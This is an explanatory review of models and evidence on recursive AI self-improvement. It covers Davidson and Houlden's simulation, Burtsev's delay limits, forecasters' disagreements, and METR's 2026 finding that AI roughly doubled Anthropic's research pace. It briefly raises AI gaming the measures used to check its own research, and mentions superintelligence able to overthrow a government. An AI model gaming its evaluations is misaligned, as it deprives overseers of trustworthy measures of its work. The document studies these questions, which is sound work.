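| 0.39 | 76% | 18 months | 0.4 months | 2 months |
| 0.2 | 87% | 26 months | 1.3 months | 3 months |
| 0 | 100% | 45 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| −0.2 | 115% | 91 months | 16 months | 11 months |

The last column includes an eightfold initial jump from the sudden arrival of all those extra researchers. Eight is the middle estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a study by Davidson and Tom Houlden. Over the first ten doublings, a jump of this size matters at least as much as the exponents. With it, even a loop that slows down at every step improves the software 1,000-fold in under a year.

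The starting figure is also uncertain. A doubling every 4.5 months is a 6.3-fold gain each year, about twice the threefold gain that Cunningham and colleagues assume. With a threefold gain, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, and the 26 months in the second row become 44. Both yearly gains come from a period when laboratories were buying many more chips, so they may be too high for a loop on fixed hardware.

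The first row is Chan and colleagues' own case. They average Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They find that progress would become ten times as fast as today in about 17 months.

But λ is usually below 1, and a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ is 0.6, as in Forethought's middle case, and r is still about 1.39, λ−β is only 0.17. Progress then takes 37 months to become ten times as fast, and the software must first become nearly a million times as good, compared with about 360 times when λ is 1.40. That much improvement might not be possible. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three fields the plausible range extends well below 1.

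### Delays before a gain returns to research

An improvement speeds up research only after it reaches the systems that do the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time.

Shortening the time between generations can accelerate progress even if the gain per generation stays the same. If each generation is 50 percent better than the last and takes six months, ability keeps doubling about every ten months. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many generations fit into five years.

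Large training runs may prevent that, since they can take three months or more. In the second row of the table, the fourth doubling takes slightly less than three months. If every doubling from then on needed its own three-month run, the ten doublings would take 33 months instead of 26. Chan and colleagues point out that laboratories can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model repeatedly, but they have no direct evidence of how far repeated improvement can go.

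In a version of Forethought's model that follows a suggestion by Eth and Davidson, laboratories halve the length of training whenever the pace of progress doubles. Each doubling of the pace then requires one extra doubling of the software. With λ−β at 0.2, that means six doublings of the software instead of five, and ten doublings take 28 months. The slowdown is small, but this assumes that software improvements can keep making training shorter.

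In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a limit on how fast an unexpected extra gain can grow, however many researchers and chips a laboratory has. Burtsev's model uses a ratio that equals r if all of each gain reaches the next round of research. In practice the ratio is lower, because some improvements fail a test or never make it into the next AI model. When the ratio is above 1, the extra gain can become at most r times as large each time the delay passes.

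With an r of 1.39 and a delay of six months, an extra 1 percent of ability can grow to at most 1.9 percent after a year. The limit is 3.7 percent with a three-month delay and 52 percent with a one-month delay. More chips bring a laboratory closer to the limit but don't raise it. Any fixed delay also removes the infinite growth in the simplest equation, because a gain can't help research until the delay has passed.

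Burtsev illustrates the model with five scenarios that share a half-year delay and differ only in the strength of the feedback. Without feedback, AI reaches human level in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. Burtsev chose the other feedback strengths to show different patterns, so the dates are not forecasts.

| Strength of feedback | Years to human level | Years from there to superintelligence |
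|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

From the top row to the bottom, the wait for human-level AI shrinks to about a fifth of its length, while the next stage shrinks to 1/160. Two forecasters could therefore roughly agree on when human-level AI will arrive but disagree completely about the year after. In the second row, the feedback is always too weak to amplify itself, but it still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

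In the bottom row, the step to superintelligence takes less time than the delay, so none of the gains made after human level can have fed back into research by then. Systems that had not yet reached human level do the research in those five months, and a laboratory that waited for human-level AI before preparing would be too late to affect them.

Burtsev also considers gains that pass between laboratories. In one scenario, three laboratories each fall below the threshold alone, but share enough that their combined feedback exceeds it. They go from human level to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Competing blocs that spend more but share less reach human level about nine months earlier, but then take 4.5 years to reach superintelligence.

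### Running out of hardware or of improvements

Physical limits can delay superintelligence even if research keeps accelerating. Suppose that superintelligence needs 100 times as much effective computing as human-level AI, and that supply grows at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year, as in one of Burtsev's illustrations. If a laboratory has twice the computing it needs when it reaches the human level, it must wait 15.6 years for the remaining 50-fold increase. If it has eight times what it needs, it must wait about ten years. Burtsev invented the 100-fold figure, and better software might lower it, but power stations and data centres would still take years to build.

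Improvements to software must run out eventually too. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is by comparing AI with people. Learning from birth to adulthood takes a person about 10^24 calculations. They assume training an AI able to take over AI research will take 10^28, so matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. After allowing for error, they use a range from 100-fold to a million-fold.

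They then list ways to improve on human learning. Brains get little data for their size, and people spend much of their lives learning things irrelevant to their work. Better teaching material would help, and AI systems can share what they know more directly than people can. Multiplying their guesses for these and other improvements gives another factor of 10^4 to 10^14. They lower the top of that range to 10^10 because some of the gains probably overlap. Altogether, software could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

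Such a list has the same weakness as Turchin's thirty doublings, because it multiplies many separate guesses into an enormous number. The largest historical gain in training efficiency that Davidson and Houlden cite is about 100-fold over three years. Still, as Eth and Davidson argued, nothing suggests that people are close to the limit.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

The simulation starts when an AI company can replace every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The supply of chips stays fixed from then on, and nobody pauses for safety checks. The model draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

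| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Percentage rise in pace from 1% more research labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A 900-fold increase in labour brings only an eightfold speed-up because the number of chips for experiments doesn't increase and because many researchers duplicate each other's work. Davidson and Houlden's growth equation gives a 15-fold speed-up. Survey answers from five AI researchers imply about 10-fold or 28-fold, depending on how the interviewer asked the question. Davidson and Houlden chose the lower eightfold figure partly because earlier, weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

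They also assume that r falls steadily as the software improves and reaches zero at the limit. With the middle values, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to that limit, or less than two years' worth of progress, so acceleration is brief in the typical case.

Davidson and Houlden assume that better software has recently produced half of all AI progress, so making three years of overall progress without more or better chips would take six years' worth of software progress. They estimate a 57 percent chance of at least three years' worth of overall progress within one year, and an 18 percent chance of at least ten years' worth.

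We can see how much the feedback contributes by removing it. Suppose software progress keeps its initial speed until it reaches the limit. Getting three years of progress in one year then takes a sixfold speed-up, and 60 percent of Davidson and Houlden's range is above that.

| At least this much progress | Within | With feedback (simulation) | At a constant initial speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
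| 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 10% |
| 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The best-known result, a roughly 60 percent chance of three years of progress in one year, therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed initial eightfold speed-up. Feedback slows progress in some runs and quickens it in others, and these effects nearly cancel for this outcome. Feedback matters much more for the extreme outcomes. The evidence for the initial speed-up, a small survey and some rough modelling, is thus a better place to start checking the 60 percent figure than the estimates of r.

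Davidson and Houlden found that shortening the training runs as progress speeds up hardly changes the results. Letting AI's contribution build up over five years, instead of arriving all at once, raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from about 17 to 32 percent. They attribute this increase to the more favourable values they used for r and the distance to the limit in the longer period.

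They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers. It assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, which the evidence on computing doesn't settle. It also assumes smooth trends, so it leaves out both a radically better kind of AI and a dead end soon after full automation. The model holds the number of chips fixed, which makes its forecast too slow if companies keep buying more. It also rules out pauses, so the forecast is too fast if people insist on checking what their systems are doing.

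### Why current forecasts disagree

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, thinks a software explosion is unlikely in the near future. He debated the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

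Erdil says they differ mainly in how much each believes in a loop that continues through many tenfold improvements on a fixed stock of chips. In the terms used here, they disagree about how far above 1 r is and how long it stays above 1. Forethought cites an earlier article in which Erdil questioned whether a software explosion would last beyond one tenfold improvement.

A forecast for a fixed date multiplies the probability that full automation comes early enough by the probability that progress is fast afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that Kokotajlo and Erdil both gave a 70 percent chance of full automation in time. If Kokotajlo gave a 75 percent chance of rapid progress after that and Erdil gave 25 percent, their forecasts would be 53 percent and 18 percent. Their real forecasts differ on dates too. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research becomes fully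 automated in 2027, while Erdil's middle estimate for full automation is 2040.

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he predicts that AI research systems will compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, about six years' worth, into one year. If the stock of chips is fixed and software accounts for half of progress, software research would have to speed up 12-fold, which is within Forethought's range but above its middle value.

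Patel's forecast depends most on whether AI can check its own research. He argues that it can, because lower error in predicting unseen text and faster learning of an unfamiliar video game are measurable signs of general progress. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is choosing measures that AI can't game and building the data to go with them. Patel replied that recent progress in basic training came more from better data than from better model designs. He added that the data improved mainly through filtering and artificial text, which AI researchers can produce without expert knowledge of other fields. This is a good reason to expect AI to do much of the work on data, but it is weaker evidence that AI can choose the right goals, since people designed the filters and decided what counted as better.

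Christiano now has one of the shortest forecasts. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* remarks that he might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. His argument against Yudkowsky implied that AI would already be doing a large share of the research before progress became very fast. It never implied a late date or a slow finish, since a continuous process can pass through that stage within months if the remaining tasks are automated quickly.

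## Checking the forecast against measured progress

Kokotajlo, Patel and Christiano all think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, so measurements should soon begin to separate their forecasts from slower ones such as Erdil's. Early data will fit several patterns, as it does at the start of a learning curve, so a forecaster needs to know which later observations would distinguish those patterns.

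### What each pattern would look like

On an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, each additional point represents roughly the same percentage gain in effective compute, so a straight line means steady compounding. The table shows how many points four hypothetical systems gain each year. In all but the first, something changes at the start of year 2.

| Year | Steady compounding | One-time jump | One-time rise in speed | Sustained acceleration |
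|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 36 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 43 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 52 |

Suppose each year-end score has a typical error of 3 points. A yearly gain is the difference between two scores, so its typical error is about 4. In year 2, the first year after the change, a gain of 30 is already too large for steady compounding. Year 3 shows whether the change was only a jump, but the accelerating system gains just 6 points more that year than in year 2, and the typical error of that comparison is about 7. The gain exceeds year 2's by 13 points in year 4 and by 22 in year 5, so it takes three or four years after the change to be fairly sure that the pace is still rising.

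Stronger acceleration is detectable sooner. If the yearly gain doubled each time, the 60 points in year 3 would be enough to detect it. Testing every three months helps less than one might expect, because three months brings only a quarter of the yearly gain, while each score is just as uncertain.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment covers about one year after an apparent change, corresponding to year 2 in the table. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the information available to them, which included scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly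 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the scores. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This judgement applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about broader ones.

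Three unreleased models contributed to the estimate. According to The Indian Express, their training finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5 because it includes the newer models. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is therefore a revision of one estimate and shouldn't be read as progress speeding up between two measurements.

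METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute, but it had also added more every year before that. This partly answers the objection that Anthropic was just spending more on computing. But it leaves out the chips that run experiments and AI agents, and a rapid rise in spending on those could speed up research for a while even if r is below 1.

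METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Rodriguez gives some of the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the findings. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doubts they can explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

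These figures allow a rough check on whether handover has happened, meaning that the same people and chips would progress half as fast without AI. If the earlier pace was 1, the present pace is 1.9. If AI supplies 80 percent of the extra 0.9, the pace without that help would be about 1.18. AI then makes progress 1.6 times as fast, so on this estimate handover is close but has not happened. If the true acceleration is threefold, the same calculation gives 2.1, which is just past handover. Both results leave out any contribution AI was already making before October 2025.

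Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting them, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Rodriguez cites Anthropic's own count, in which the share of research work that Claude did from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August. If that quarter took no time and people did everything else as before, research would go only 1.33 times as fast. Any larger speedup has to come from AI's help with the other three-quarters.

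This share is more relevant to the feedback condition than a test score because it concerns how much of the research AI can do. The AI writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the data cover less than a year, and the last tasks may be harder to automate than the first quarter of the tasks.

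METR also looked for obstacles and found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it has little confidence in the conclusion.

### What outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

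Outsiders can examine the index scores behind the doubling and argue about how to fit a trend to them. But the reasons for crediting AI with 80 percent of the doubling are mostly redacted, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. That attribution matters more for a takeoff forecast than the doubling itself, because a doubling that came from a new training method would not be evidence of feedback.

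Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up research at the company but thought it hard to say by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which McCandlish also defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other companies a roadmap. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to the thresholds in its safety policy.

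One of those thresholds concerns speed. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches it when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic then wrote in its stock market listing documents that it might imminently meet the threshold.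 Rodriguez cites a later filing in which the company acknowledged that it had met the threshold.

A doubling in the pace of progress doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, because a large enough boost from AI can double the pace even when r is below 1.

### A steeper line or a single jump

Estimates of this kind depend heavily on when the change is assumed to begin. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic calculated how fast its index had risen before and after various models. If the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times the earlier rate. If it began with Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times the earlier rate. The second calculation had very little data from after the change, and one unusually capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, largely determined the result.

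Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, which Anthropic then estimated at 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a later release, was only 1 point above the same trend. The jump seems to have come from one large model. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, and inferred that it might be about five times as large. A company can reach future abilities sooner by training a much larger model, but it can't keep increasing model size at that rate. At the time, Todd found this explanation more plausible than a large gain in researchers' productivity.

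The three newer models make a pure jump harder to defend, because after a pure jump scores would have returned to the old slope. A jump combined with a smaller rise in speed is still possible. Rodriguez cites the philosopher Toby Ord, whose reading allows for a one-time benefit from Mythos's bigger training run. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) refitted the scores from METR's graph in several ways, and the table compares the results.

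| Reading of the scores | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Steeper line from October 2025, with no jump (METR) | 1.9 |
| Jump at Mythos Preview, then a steeper line after ten weeks (dprkay) | 1.69 |
| Jump at Mythos Preview, with a steeper line at once (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| One-time benefit from a larger training run (Ord) | 1.4 |

All four readings include some acceleration, but they differ in how much. METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods and other sets of tests and models, and nearly every version gave a result close to two. Those checks address some sources of error, but not the shortness of the record. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. That is a fair defence of METR, but it means the conclusion rests mainly on evidence that outsiders can't examine.

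dprkay's preferred interpretation is that progress went about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has reached about twice the old pace only recently. Two increases within a year would look like sustained acceleration. The scores are too few and too uncertain to show this, as dprkay acknowledges, but another year of data could.

A steeper line that lasts could also have another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continued into November 2026, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist points to Epoch AI's test for acceleration, which uses an index of the best public models from all companies. The index's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic caught up and took the lead. nostalgebraist suggests that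 both changes may reflect the same improvement, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later.

It's a strong objection because nobody credits the 2024 change to AI agents, which were too weak at the time. A new training method can evidently double the pace of progress for at least a year, and METR's public data show no more than that for Anthropic. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role at first, and that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past, as it would if Anthropic were partly catching up.

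The two explanations make different predictions. If Anthropic adopted a method that OpenAI already had, its line should stay straight, and OpenAI's should not steepen again. If AI research assistants are responsible, both lines should steepen as the assistants improve, including at companies that adopted reasoning early.

### What a doubled pace requires

Cotra argues that if AI did double Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. If software efficiency and training compute each used to supply half of the growth in effective compute, and training compute grows as before, software must improve three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. If software used to supply two-thirds of the growth, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

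Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments have equal weight, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. The labour required depends heavily on the weights. With a weight of 0.7 on labour, tripling the speed of software progress takes 4.8 times as much labour instead of 9.

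A fixed boost to research effort would not hold progress at the new pace, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. The growth equation can be used to estimate how quickly the effect might fade. Suppose that software efficiency used to rise fourfold a year, β is 0.5, staff and chips keep growing as before, and a one-time increase in research effort triples the pace of software progress. That pace would fall to 1.5 times the old one after a year and 1.2 times after two. If training compute supplied half of the earlier growth, overall progress would fall from twice its old rate to 1.25 times within the first year.

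Cotra therefore argues that AI's help must keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, and estimates that AI now boosts labour about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. This would have surprised many close observers. thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR had also thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because it would require a remarkable increase in some other input.

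But even a lasting increase in speed requires weaker feedback than takeoff does. Let s be the strength of the software feedback loop, scaled so that acceleration requires s > 1. If s is below 1 and staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, the growth equation implies that software progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − s) times the pace it would have without feedback.

| Strength of the loop (s) | Eventual pace of software progress |
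|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |

The strength of about 0.6 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation would therefore be enough for the low end of Cotra's 2.5 to 3, while Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 would not. If the doubling lasts and most of it comes from AI, Naam's estimate is probably too low, but the loop could still be well short of the threshold. While staff and chips are still growing, a forecaster would have to see the pace keep rising year after year to conclude that s had passed 1. It would be easier to judge if staff and chips stopped growing, because progress would then slow if s were below 1.

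### Code, polls and a controlled trial

Anthropic's count of merged code is precise, but it measures only the quantity of one input to research. Kwa (2026) tries to estimate what eight times as much code implies about a researcher's total output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and finds that coding agents alone more than doubled output in every standard economic model applied. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

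A simple model shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose a researcher's output rises by w percent when the amount of code rises by 1 percent and other work stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^w. Output rises 2.8-fold if w is one-half, doubles if w is one-third, and rises by only about half if w is one-fifth. If w is one-third but half of the new lines add nothing useful, output is 1.6 times its old level. Kwa's inference is evidence that AI speeds up researchers, which feedback requires, but a single estimate of output can't show whether the next model will speed them up more.

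Test results for coding have a similar limit. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76 percent of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another 50-point rise is impossible, so this measure will flatten even if progress speeds up. Code that passes a test also may not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* describes a March 2026 experiment in which the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the code that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic checks.

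Staff polls cover the whole job, including the parts nobody can count, and they give the largest numbers. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview in the spring, and by October users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that the fourfold figure, taken literally, would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. In April, Redwood considered this very unlikely and guessed that the speed-up was about 1.55 times.

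METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence. Staff answered them quickly and informally on Slack, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are generally hard to get. Cotra's tenfold estimate is close to the 12-fold one, but this is modest support, since a different weight on labour would have halved it.

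Even taken at face value, the polls don't show that the loop has passed the threshold. The reported gain tripled from spring to autumn. In that half-year, Anthropic's models gained roughly 14 or 15 points on its index, at a rate of about 29 points a year. Each point therefore came with about 8 percent more output, below the threshold of about 15 percent that Cunningham and colleagues estimate. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's index may not have quite the same scale as Epoch's and the two polls may have reached different people.

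In a 2025 trial by METR, sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Because of the random assignment, the trial is much better evidence of AI's effect on these tasks than a poll would be. It also shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

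The tools dated from early 2025, however, before the change at Anthropic. By February 2026, METR (2026) had new data suggesting a speedup instead of a slowdown. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The method had also become harder to use, because some programmers didn't want to work without AI and refused to take part or held back certain tasks. Those were probably the people and tasks that benefited most, so the estimate may understate the time saved. Both rounds measured the speed of individual tasks. To test whether AI's help speeds up AI development, METR would have to repeat the trial with successive models and find out how much each one helped develop the next.

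### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Public data give some independent support for the higher speed. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli, whose model separates efficiency from capability, tried to check METR's result with published scores. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it. That makes an error specific to Anthropic's private data less likely, but it doesn't remove problems that public and private scores share, such as companies training their models with the tests in mind or test designers choosing new problems based on what models can already do.

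Discoveries are harder to inflate than test scores. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate. People outside the laboratories can inspect these results, but the records can still mislead. A count gives a minor result the same weight as a famous one, and a rise may reflect more people searching or more money spent on computing. Some results also become public long after the work is finished.

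Of the three fields, algorithms bear most on takeoff because better ones can directly improve the next model. Faster discovery in mathematics or cybersecurity would show that AI had become more useful there, but few of those results improve the next model. Even for algorithms, a forecaster would need to compare the increase in discoveries with the increase in effort, as in any estimate of r.

Mathematics also shows how an index can miss real progress. Rodriguez reports that METR observed little acceleration in AI's scores on mathematics tests, even though AI has begun to solve famous problems that people had failed to solve for decades. METR lists this as one reason its estimate might be too low, and the index's concentration on easily checked tasks as one reason the estimate might be too high.

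*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research and concluded that those abilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. The less precise the measurements, the longer a forecaster has to wait to check a forecast. If the typical error in the invented scores were 6 points instead of 3, the 13-point difference in year 4 would be hardly larger than the typical error of the comparison, and the 22-point difference in year 5 would still leave some doubt.
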